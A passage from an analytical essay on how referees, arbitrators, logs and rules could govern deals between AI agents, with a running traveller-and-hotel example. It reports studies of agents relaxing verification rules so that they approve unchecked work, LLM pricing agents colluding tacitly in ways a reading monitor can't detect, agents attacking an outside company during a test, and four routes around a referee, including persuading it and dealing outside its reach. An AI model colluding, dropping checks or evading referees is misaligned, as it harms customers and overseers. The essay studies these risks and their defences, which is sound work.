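Nakatsu and Wang think the drafts probably left out the one requirement that the model's writing instructions had not named, which was to present the service as extra capacity for an overstretched team. A judge built from the same model, they argue, "shares the blind spot". That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The software didn't save the drafts, so nobody can check what was missing. The code accepted fewer phrasings than the executive did, so some of the rejected drafts might have worked. Nakatsu and Wang didn't test another model as judge, so we don't know whether a different one would have noticed the gap. They also added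 this comparison after seeing the data, and it rests on five drafts in one sales scenario that their company designed.

It is also a little unfair to the judge, which did not have the list of phrases, since a human arbitrator would also fail to enforce a clause she had not seen.

Another result from the same experiment counts more heavily against the judge, because the judge did have the relevant rule. The written rules require every message to lead with a question. In two of the versions, the judge approved all 29 messages it reviewed, although four contained no question mark. The code caught all four, and the model then rewrote them.

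Code is good at jobs like spotting a missing question mark. Nakatsu and Wang recommend putting the conditions for acceptance in code and leaving the talking to the model, which is sensible when someone can write the conditions down but doesn't help with the quiet room. A designer could reasonably use code to check every rule it can and leave the rest to the AI judge, but the judge would then decide only questions where no simple test can catch its mistakes.

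As for whether an agent can win the judge over, neither Nakatsu and Wang's experiment nor Agoran's had an agent try.

### Judgment after the deal

A judge that works after the deal has more time and a fixed record, and a person can check its work. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers arbitration, has built a service along these lines. Dominic Sinnott, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, dates its launch to 3 November 2025. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

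1. Both parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They check that the AI has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a decision, called an award, with citations to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

The parties never see the AI's draft. The service began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties have to opt in, so the traveller couldn't use it against her hotel. The association reports that early tests resolved cases 20–25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%. These self-reported figures don't measure the quality of the awards. It would be more useful to know how often the human arbitrators change the draft, because their review offers little protection if they nearly always sign it as written.

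The American Arbitration Association calls the award "final, binding" and describes no appeal within the service. Under American law either party can ask a court to set an arbitration award aside, but only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator's evident bias. An ordinary factual mistake is usually not enough. If the AI misreads an invoice and the human arbitrator misses the error, the award will probably stand. The human review is therefore the main safeguard, and the association's June 2026 statement, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, says that the human remains responsible for the award. The association also sells a simulator that gives one party a nonbinding mock decision for planning.

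The association's other project, the Legal Context Protocol, is a standard for legal terms that it runs with the software company Integra Ledger. It is meant to establish what two agents agreed, because an arbitrator can't judge their deal without knowing that, and each company may hold a different record. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how it works. Before the traveller's agent commits, it retrieves the hotel's terms and compares them with a hash that the hotel has quoted for this sale. The payment record then includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the hotel later claims that the booking was non-refundable, the traveller can recompute the hash from her copy and show which terms applied.

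The protocol is not itself a referee, because it doesn't block payments or rule on complaints. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* states that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable, and that it doesn't deal with a model's mistakes or with an agent that lacked authority to make the deal. The parties choose the governing law and how they will resolve disputes. Any right of appeal depends on that choice, since a court's judgment can usually be appealed and a binding arbitration award mostly can't. The protocol also proves only what is in the terms. If the hotel's agent promised a quiet room during the conversation and nobody wrote that into the terms, the traveller can't use the hash to prove the promise.

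Cost is another limit on judging after the fact. A traveller who stands to gain $45 from a booking is unlikely to pay an arbitrator to decide whether her room was quiet. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory part of the documentation, lists arbitration, mediation and escrow among the options. For large numbers of small transactions, where a dispute would cost more than it is worth, it suggests having a trusted program compare what the seller promised with what the buyer received, before or around the time of payment.

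## The case for relying on the agents themselves

The traveller would have little need for a referee if the hotel's agent never lied and her own agent was hard to fool. People who hold this view would focus on building better negotiators and give the referee a small role, or do without one.

The best argument for relying on the agents themselves is that they can avoid misconduct that referees would miss. An agent that reliably avoids lying doesn't need a rulebook that foresees every lie. Human negotiation already works partly this way. No court screens the letters a lawyer sends to the other side, so a lot depends on her training and sense of duty. In October, *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other party, before sending its own agents to negotiate.

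Each check by a referee also adds to the cost of a transaction, offsetting some of the savings that agents could bring. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to transform digital markets by making it much cheaper to search, negotiate and transact.

### Markets with few rules

Project Deal, Anthropic's trial with 69 of its employees, is the best evidence that agents can trade without much refereeing. In December 2025, each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they would buy and sell and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and put the agents in a Slack channel. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents found partners, made offers and closed 186 deals "without a prebaked negotiation protocol". Participants rated the deals' fairness at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to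 7 (unfair to the other). Almost half said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran a hidden experiment with four copies of the market, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

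People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

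The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for people with Opus. In the two mixed markets, 28 participants had each model once. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If people can't tell when their agent has got them a worse price, their good fairness ratings are weak evidence that the market treated them well. The conditions were also gentle, because the traders were colleagues who each had $100 from their employer and met in person to hand over the goods. Anyone whose agent had cheated would have had to face the victim at work. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially adversarial, and that it does not think people should deploy agents that close deals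 without asking their users.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), removed some of the noise. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told an agent about their tastes in a chat of about five minutes. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood them. The agent put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as its user did. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, although guessing would score 50%.

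The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. This strengthens the case against referees, because no rule about offers will get the traveller a quiet room if her agent doesn't know that she sleeps badly.

Anthropic then reran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Similarly, in Project Deal, users who asked their agents to bargain aggressively didn't sell significantly more items or get significantly better prices. So a traveller with a weak agent probably can't get better results by telling it to try harder. She would need a better agent, and she might not realise that she needs one.

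### Training agents to keep a rule

If instructions have so little effect, a developer can try changing the model. In November, Luo, Fu and colleagues (*PROVE*, 2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and retrain. They wanted the model to keep following a rule that experience seemed to teach it to break.

They used a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang devised. Two agents each complete a task, such as analysing some code, and then judge whether the other's answer is correct. They do this ten times and remember the earlier rounds. The rule is to accept the other agent's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. In the main version, messages are too short to carry the log, so the rule requires each agent to reject every time. But both agents earn 10 points for every correct verdict, and untrained agents solve about 87% of their tasks. Without the log, accepting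 therefore earns an average of 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 points, and rejecting earns 1.3.

An agent that follows the rule repeatedly learns that its verdict was wrong. In the original study's records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote themselves a note relaxing the rule before first accepting work without the log. In Luo and colleagues' own runs, every untrained agent had done so by the sixth round.

Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the log. This is much milder than three hotels keeping prices up, since most of the work is correct and neither agent plans anything. Still, anyone relying on the agents to check each other would get approvals without any checking.

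A penalty for approving bad work seems like the obvious remedy. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty of λ for accepting bad work. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it blindly still pays whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87, the penalty has to exceed about 11 points to change that. At p = 0.95, it has to exceed 36, so the penalty must grow as the agents get better at their tasks.

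PROVE avoids this by rewarding the evidence behind a verdict. If the full log hasn't arrived, accepting scores −1 and rejecting scores 0, whether or not the work was good. If it has arrived, a right verdict scores +1 and a wrong one −1. These scores affect only training. In the game, the agents still see the original points and still learn that their rejections were "wrong". The researchers also rewarded the agents for solving their own tasks, because a version trained without that reward got worse at them.

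Training took 192 games of six rounds each. Luo and colleagues then tested the model over ten rounds on ten sequences of tasks that they had kept out of training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both agents accepted without the log* | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log* | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Bad work rejected | 25.0% | 70.4% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

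*Games in which the log could not be sent. The other rows also include games in which it could.

The trained model accepted the work 92.3% of the time when the full log arrived, almost exactly as often as before, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. It also followed the rule when the researchers reworded it. The trained agents still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule, but they acted on such a note in the next round only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

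A traveller can train only her own agent, so the most relevant test for opposed parties paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so training mostly protected the rule on that side. The untrained agent did so in 69.0% of its verdicts, which is not detectably different from its rate before the other agent was trained.

PROVE is good evidence that training can make a model keep a rule under steady pressure to drop it. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because its two agents share a score and neither gains by deceiving the other, whereas a hotel can gain a great deal from deceiving a guest. The evidence also comes from one model in one game, where a program could check whether the log had arrived. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess, which would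 exclude a dispute over whether a room is quiet.

### A test before trading

Training can reassure the other side only if that side can tell that it worked, and a certificate could show this. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) argue that the law should require a behavioural test before reasoning models make decisions that affect markets. These models write out intermediate steps before answering. Riemer and colleagues would assume that such agents will collude unless the firm that wants to use one shows otherwise.

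Their experiments put agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in charge of prices at competing firms. Economists call this a Bertrand game. In hotel terms, the number of guests who choose hotel i is

β · e^((aᵢ − pᵢ/α)/μ) / (Σⱼ e^((aⱼ − pⱼ/α)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)).

Here pᵢ and aᵢ are hotel i's price and appeal, and a₀ is the appeal of staying at home. The sum covers all the hotels. When μ is small, guests see the hotels as nearly interchangeable, so a small discount attracts most guests. The other two symbols only set the units of money and the number of possible guests.

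An example with two equally attractive hotels shows the temptation. Each hotel spends $100 a night per occupied room, and the parameters are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25, α = $100 and β = 100 guests.

| Prices | Nightly profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge $147 | About $2,200 each |
| Both charge $193 | About $3,400 each |
| One charges $166, the other $193 | About $4,100 for the cheaper hotel, $2,000 for the other |

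If the hotels compete for only one night, each has a reason to undercut the other, and prices settle at $147, where neither gains by changing its price. Over many nights, both may stay at $193 because each expects a discount to start a price war. People find this hard to arrange without talking, partly because they could settle on so many other prices between $147 and $193.

The DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude in this tacit way, even when their prompts prohibited it. Riemer and colleagues also found that they could steer the agents towards either extreme collusion or strong competition, and that another language model couldn't distinguish the two by reading the agents' written reasoning.

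The economist Joseph Harrington has suggested policing pricing software either by examining how it works or by simulating how it behaves. If the agents' written reasoning reveals nothing, only simulation is left, and this is the core of the argument for testing. Waiting to prosecute is unlikely to work well, because competition law mostly punishes agreements, and these agents leave no evidence of one. California has recently made it easier to bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy, but Riemer and colleagues think the law still relies too heavily on proof of intent.

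They answer several objections. One is that human managers may lawfully match each other's prices, so banning agents from doing the same would be a double standard. They reply that the law tolerates price matching by people because it is hard to sustain and hard to prove, and that software may not find it hard to sustain. That seems right, but it supports changing the law on tacit collusion as much as it supports certificates. Another objection is that a simulated market is too simple. They reply that real markets have features that make coordination easier, such as predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors. But real markets also have shifting demand and sometimes many sellers, which make coordination harder, so the results don't show how often deployed agents would collude.

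The same doubt applies to the certificate. A test is useful only to the extent that it resembles the market in which the agent will work, and a pricing game doesn't reveal whether an agent invents rival guests. Riemer and colleagues report early signs that they can steer agents towards competition in a way that carries over between situations, but they say a comprehensive certification still has to be developed. The steering result is also a problem for certification, because if someone can change an agent from competitive to collusive without leaving a visible trace, a certificate for the underlying model is weak evidence of how the version a hotel runs will behave.

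### What the other side can't check

The traveller can't inspect or retrain the hotel's agent, and the hotel may have little reason to make it honest if a pushier agent earns more. Riemer and colleagues make this point about pricing software, arguing that competition between AI vendors won't protect customers if firms want the agent that raises profits most.

An agent that behaves well today may behave differently after an upgrade that the other side never hears about. Shi, Zhang and Yang tested ten models on the same ten task sequences. Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 68% of rounds, and its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, colluded in 83%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the ten at solving the tasks, colluded in 82%, while Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14%. Ten sequences per model is a small sample, but there is no sign that more capable models are more obedient. Honesty also varies between models.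 In the auctions, one Llama model always bid its true value and another almost never did.

Instructions are a poor substitute for training. In the one experiment that compared no rules, a rule in the prompt and a referee, the prompt rule barely reduced severe market division, while the referee nearly eliminated it. Even a well-behaved agent can obey a command hidden in a hotel's room description.

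Testing agents one at a time can also miss problems that arise only when they interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents that ended in coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to serious failures across a system. For example, a habit of matching the last price seen does little damage in one hotel's agent, but it could keep prices high if every hotel in town used the same model.

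### Agents that still need a referee

The best reply to these objections is that good agents and referees complement each other. A trained agent can insist on seeing the evidence, but something else has to guarantee that the evidence is real. Luo and colleagues come close to saying this, even though their method only changes the agent. They write that using it in practice requires "an evidence channel outside the agents' reach", such as signed records or a log that nobody can edit, because agents have falsified their own records before.

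The comparison with lawyers supports the same reply. A lawyer's honesty depends partly on her character, but she can also lose her licence for lying, and a court can throw out a contract that her client obtained by fraud. Anthropic likewise does not present Project Deal as a reason to do without outside rules, and says that the legal and policy frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" and that society needs to move quickly.

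The trial also shows that users would still need better agents, even with better rules. An arbiter that worked from the two sides' limits could have set the same price for the broken bike whichever model was selling it. But one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and a referee would have had no reason to stop the purchase.

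## Can the agents change the rules?

Luo and colleagues could train an agent to insist on seeing a log, but the log still had to come from a source the agents couldn't edit. The rules need the same protection. Supporters of hard rules say an agent can't change a rule it has no access to. Sceptics point out that every referee is software, and whoever runs it can rewrite it. Agents may well look for weaknesses to exploit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that had attacked an outside company during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test scored them.

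### Four ways around a rule

Suppose the hotel must forfeit a $100 deposit if it raises the price after the traveller accepts. The rule could stop binding the hotel in four ways, and each needs its own defence.

| Route | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Altering what the referee reads | Someone changes $100 to $1 in the rule file | Separate processes and write permissions |
| Persuading the referee | The hotel's agent argues that the increase was only a correction | Terms fixed when the task begins, and applied by code |
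| Amending the rule lawfully | The hotels on the platform vote to abolish the deposit | Rules that are hard to amend, and a vote for the people they protect |
| Dealing outside the referee's reach | The hotel's agent takes the booking by email, where no deposit applies | Only the referee can move the money or confirm the room |

Separate processes and write permissions are ordinary computer security. The operating system gives the referee and each agent separate memory and accounts. The hotel's agent can send the referee a message, but only the referee's account can write to the rule file. This protection fails if an administrator gives the agent's account too much access, or if the hotel's own platform runs the referee. It also doesn't stop the hotel from giving the referee false information, such as a false time for a price increase that its booking system reports. A signature on the report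 would show only that it came from the hotel, not that it was accurate.

Fixing the terms prevents anything said in the conversation from changing the rule. The A2A checker treats its deadline this way. An AI judge can't have this protection on questions that need discretion, because it has to consider arguments. The drawback of fixed terms is that any mistake in them also remains in place.

A designer can stop outside deals by limiting who holds the credentials needed to carry them out. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a design for verifying what agents do, in which only the component that carries out approved actions has these credentials. If the hotel's agent has no password for the reservation system, it can't confirm a room by email. The hotel's manager still can, so this restrains the agents more than their principals.

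### What a digest can and can't do

A digest is a hash of a whole file, the kind of short code used to commit a bidder to a sealed bid. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues record two digests of their manifest, one for the exact file and one for its meaning.

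Suppose the platform publishes its rulebook on Monday, and the traveller's agent saves the digest. That night, someone changes the hotel's deposit from $100 to $1. On Tuesday the traveller accepts a price of $955, and the hotel then raises it to $1,000. If she pays, the hotel gains $45 and forfeits the $1 deposit, so it earns $44 by breaking its promise. Under the original rule it would have lost $55. On Wednesday her agent recomputes the digest and finds that it doesn't match. This is good evidence that the file has changed, but she can't tell from the digest who changed it, and the referee has already applied the new rule.

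A program could compare the digests before every deal and prevent the harm by blocking the deal if they differ. Whoever can edit the rulebook must not be able to edit that program or the saved digest.

An append-only log uses digests to protect the history of a deal. Each entry's digest covers both the entry and the previous digest:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash method. If the platform later alters Tuesday's entry, its digest changes, and so does every digest after it. The platform could recompute them all, but anyone who had kept a recent one would notice. The log is therefore only as good as the copies that outsiders keep.

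A log also can't show an action that was never recorded in it. *Proof of Execution* shows that the log is complete if only the component that carries out actions has the credentials to do so. Its estimate of how often the proof could be wrong includes explicit terms for the remaining doubts about deployment, such as an incomplete record or an inaccurate clock. These terms are more useful to the traveller than a promise that the log is tamper-proof, because she can ask how the platform justifies each one.

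### The DAO and "immutable" code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Each computer runs the program itself and rejects any result that doesn't follow from the code. If a smart contract held the hotel's deposit, the hotel couldn't reduce it to $1 by editing a file on one server. But some contracts let their owner replace the code, so the traveller would have to check for that first.

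People can override such a contract if enough of them want to, as they did in 2016. That spring, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts. Under its terms, the code prevailed over any description of it. In June someone used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. Because the code allowed this, it was arguably within the rules.

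A delay in the contract prevented whoever took the money from withdrawing it for several weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software, which most of the network adopted on 20 July. It left the fund's code unchanged but moved the ether to another contract, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the reversal and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

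A blockchain's rules last only as long as the people who run it choose to keep them. They still protect the traveller fairly well. Reversing The DAO's losses took a month of public argument and the cooperation of most of a network, and nobody would organise that over a $955 booking. On a platform that one company runs, an administrator could make such a reversal in a minute. The DAO reversal was also useful, since the taker would have kept the 3.6 million ether if nobody could have overridden the contract.

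A smart contract's other weakness is that it can't verify whether the traveller got her room. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents, discusses ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard with permanent registries where validators can record their findings about agents. The standard doesn't specify how validators should reach those findings or what a finding has to establish, so a permanent record of a finding doesn't show that it's true.

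### Proving the point in dispute

Attested hardware can help when one company runs the referee. Some processors run a program in an area of memory that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a digest of the program and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. The traveller's agent can then check the signature and compare the digest with that of the published code. A designer can also release the payment key only to a program with the right digest, so an altered referee can't complete a deal. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer, though, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips.

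Even a perfect attestation may not save a deal, because proof helps only when it covers the point in dispute. Xie distinguishes between signal evidence, which shows what information the seller's agent received and its source, and execution evidence, which shows that the agent followed its stated pricing rule.

Suppose the traveller isn't sure how much she will like the room. It could be worth $800 or $1,200 to her, and her agent considers the two equally likely, so its estimate is $1,000. Her mandate says that the price must leave her at least 10% of the estimated value, which gives a limit of $900. The hotel asks $955 whatever its own information says, so the price tells her nothing. But the hotel has reviews from similar guests that point to the right value 80% of the time, and they point to $1,200. If it proves this, her agent's estimate rises to

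0.8 × $1,200 + 0.2 × $800 = $1,120,

and its limit rises to $1,008.

She might also suspect that the hotel's software ignored its pricing rule. If her agent puts the chance of that at 60% and counts it as a loss of $100, it lowers its limit by $60 until the hotel proves otherwise. These are the highest prices it would accept:

| What the hotel proves | Traveller trusts the software | Traveller suspects the software |
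|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $900 | $840 |
| It followed its pricing rule | $900 | $900 |
| Its reviews point to $1,200 | $1,008 | $948 |
| Both | $1,008 | $1,008 |

At $955, proof that the hotel followed its rule is never enough, because the traveller still doubts that the room is worth the money. Proof of the reviews is enough only if she already trusts the software.

A claim about a price may also depend on separate proofs of what the principal authorised, which data the agent used and which code it ran. Xie's benchmark multiplies their coverage, so three proofs that each cover 90% of what they should would together cover about 73% (0.9³).

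Better proof could also change what the principals ask for. In one of Xie's worked examples, the seller keeps its freedom to charge high prices when there is no attestation, and the buyer demands at least 25% of the estimated value. With attestation, the seller commits to restraint and the buyer settles for 5%. The seller's payoff rises by about 29%, before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen and has no data on how often it would. A seller may also pay for proof that only helps it justify a higher price.

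### Who may amend the rules

A secure chip doesn't block a rule change that follows the proper procedure, so someone has to decide what that procedure is. The philosopher Peter Suber explored this problem in the early 1980s with Nomic. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) quotes his description of it as "a game in which changing the rules is a move".

Nomic starts with 16 entrenched rules and 13 ordinary ones. If an entrenched rule conflicts with an ordinary one, the entrenched rule takes precedence. To change an entrenched rule, the players must first agree unanimously to make it ordinary, and can then amend it. Amending an ordinary rule requires a unanimous vote at first, but only a simple majority after everyone has had two turns. Suber called the entrenched rules "immutable", though players can amend any of them this way, including the first, which tells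 players to obey the rules.

If only the traveller and one hotel vote, and rule changes must be unanimous, each of them has a veto. If she shares a platform with three hotels and a majority is enough, the hotels can abolish the deposit by three votes to one. The platform could prevent this by requiring a unanimous vote to change the deposit, but only if it also protected that voting requirement from a majority vote. Otherwise the hotels could first replace unanimity with a majority and then abolish the deposit.

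Self-amendment is also awkward for a software referee. Suber observed that a program that tracked Nomic's rules and judged its moves would need constant modification as the rules changed. Designers can avoid this by letting agents change some rules but not the software that interprets them.

### Laws that agents write for themselves

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built such a system around a simulated fishery. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and each needs 7 tons of fish a round to survive. After each catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100 tons, the agents can catch 50 tons a round indefinitely, more than the 35 they need in total. In two harsher versions, the capacity falls to 65 or 56 tons, which lowers the sustainable catch to 32.5 or 28 tons.

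The agents write their laws as short Python programs. A law can set catch limits and penalties, move resources between accounts, or expel a member. It can't create fish or alter the lake's capacity. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game, shows the voters its immediate effects, and rejects anything forbidden. If a majority approves the law, it runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it. The same software corrects any forbidden effect that appears later, and the agents can't amend that software.

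Rehm compared this with a version in which the agents could talk but not legislate, running each version 40 times with eight language models. At full capacity, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75.0% with it. The difference was not significant after correction for six comparisons (p = 0.211, or 0.035 uncorrected). Lawmaking had no significant effect on this measure in the harsher versions either. The share was 5.0% with or without lawmaking when capacity fell to 65, and zero without it and 2.5% with it when capacity fell to 56.

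In the harshest version, the lake can't feed all five agents, who start with no savings. The agents proposed laws that would have reduced their number but seldom passed them. Across all three versions, laws whose preview named an agent to expel passed only 1.6% of the time. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival in the harshest version from 2.5% to 15.0%, though this could be chance (p = 0.062). This option is also unattractive for opposing parties, since each would want its own agent to have that power.

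Rehm then put variants of a single expulsion law to a vote. Approval was 8.3% when the preview named an agent that would leave at once, and 54.7% when the expulsion would come in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects. Most voters had understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of those who saw a summary of it mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. Adding a line that named the agent to be expelled lowered approval only to 32.6%.

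A hotel that wanted to abolish refunds might therefore do better to propose the change for next season. The referee could respond by simulating how each amendment would affect future cases and identifying who would lose from it. This would probably reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

The fishery shows that agents can change ordinary rules while the underlying rules stay fixed. It doesn't show whether they would try to change the underlying rules, and Rehm leaves that kind of constitutional amendment to later work. The agents also had a common interest in keeping the lake alive, while the traveller and the hotel share only an interest in reaching a deal. In an earlier study, *NomicLaw* (2025), language models proposed legal rules and voted on them for points over five rounds, but Rehm notes that nothing carried those rules out.

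### When both sides agree to a change

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* how agents can destroy a useful rule even when every change needs unanimous consent.

In the game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. This raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else has any use for the adapted product. After the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000. The seller does best to accept and lose $7,000 instead of $8,000. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product.

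A contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, and each side then gains $7,000. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and renegotiate, it can offer $1,000 again. The seller would accept, so the contract would no longer protect it.

Yao and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which they told to maximise profit. These are the shares of sellers who adapted the product, alongside results from an earlier experiment with people:

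| Contract | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option that the parties can renegotiate | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option that they can't renegotiate | 90.9% | 100% |

Each figure for the agents covers 288 games. In a separate experiment, removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change these results. When Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting the product only added cost, no seller adapted it, so the agents weren't simply reacting to the word "option".

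Many people seem to treat an agreed price as binding even when they could reopen it, but these agents didn't. Each game was a single encounter, so the buyer didn't risk losing future business, as it might in a real market. Still, the result is a good reason for a referee to refuse some changes that both agents want. However, if the seller hasn't adapted the product, the strict option blocks a sale that would still be worth $10,000 to the buyer.

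### Rules from inside and outside

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents agreed among themselves with rules that an automated search produced in advance. In the first method, six agents proposed amendments and voted on them every ten turns. In the second, a language model generated rulebooks, simulations scored them, and the search kept improving the better ones for 30 rounds. The winning rulebook then stayed fixed.

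They tried both methods in three games. In the grid world, two teams gathered materials for building projects. In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. In the trading game, agents with private goals exchanged resources in pairs. The score rises with productivity and survival and falls with conflict. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

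| Game | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The score measures wealth in the public goods game against what full contributions would earn at the same multiplier, so readers can compare methods within a row but not between rows.

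The search did best in the grid world and in the original public goods game, where its rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 0.75 without changing these rules. Each contributed token now lost a quarter of its value, and the same rules gave the worst result of the three. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adjust, which is the experiment's best argument for allowing amendments. A new search might also have found better rules, but someone would have had to notice the change and run it.

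None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules told members to punish one another at their own expense. Niranjani and colleagues infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the ten trading groups had no action for punishing anyone. Also, 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties that they seem to have expected the game to enforce, but the game did not enforce them.

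The rules were all text in the agents' prompts, and nothing enforced them. The experiment compares two methods of writing such rules, so it can't show which would produce better enforced rules. It also used only one language model. The most relevant result for the traveller and the hotel is from trading, where agents bargained in pairs with private information and neither method had a detectable effect.

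### A test that would settle it

No experiment described so far gave opposed agents both a reason to change an outside referee's rules and a realistic chance to do it. Marsden and colleagues' ledger held up well, for example, but none of its users had anything to gain by evading it.

A decisive test would run many simulated bookings on an isolated network, under a rule that costs one side money, such as the $100 deposit. Each of the four routes would be open in some runs and closed in others. Some agents would have ordinary instructions to get a good price, and skilled testers would direct others to escape the rule. The researchers would count the attempts and, separately, the changes that took effect before any money moved. They would also record whether the other principal found out in time to stop the deal.

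If agents often tried to change the rules and never succeeded when the routes were closed, that would support the case for hard rules. If no agent tried, the test would provide little evidence about the defences. A clean result would also need many runs, because after 300 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, or up to 10,000 broken rules in a million attempts. An independent organisation should run the test and repeat it as new models appear, because the company that built the referee has an interest in it passing.

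## Do referees prevent collusion?

Agents can collude without changing any rule. If three hotels' agents all stop discounting at $990, every offer they make follows the rules. A referee can watch for this and punish it, or the market's designer can try to make collusion unprofitable. Either way, the referee has to stay neutral, and its operator may have reasons to bias it.

### Sellers under observation

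In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market to test what happens when an AI overseer watches. GPT-4.1 controlled five buyers and five sellers. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each price halfway between the two. Each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, and nothing in the prompt suggested using these messages to collude.

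In the watched version, another language model scored the sellers' messages each round from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). The sellers knew they were being monitored, and their prompt warned that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. After the first score of 4, no seller could send more than five characters at a time for the rest of the session. Some versions also included a message from the seller's chief executive, threatening to decommission the agent if its profit margins weren't healthy.

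| Condition | Average price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't send messages | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 |

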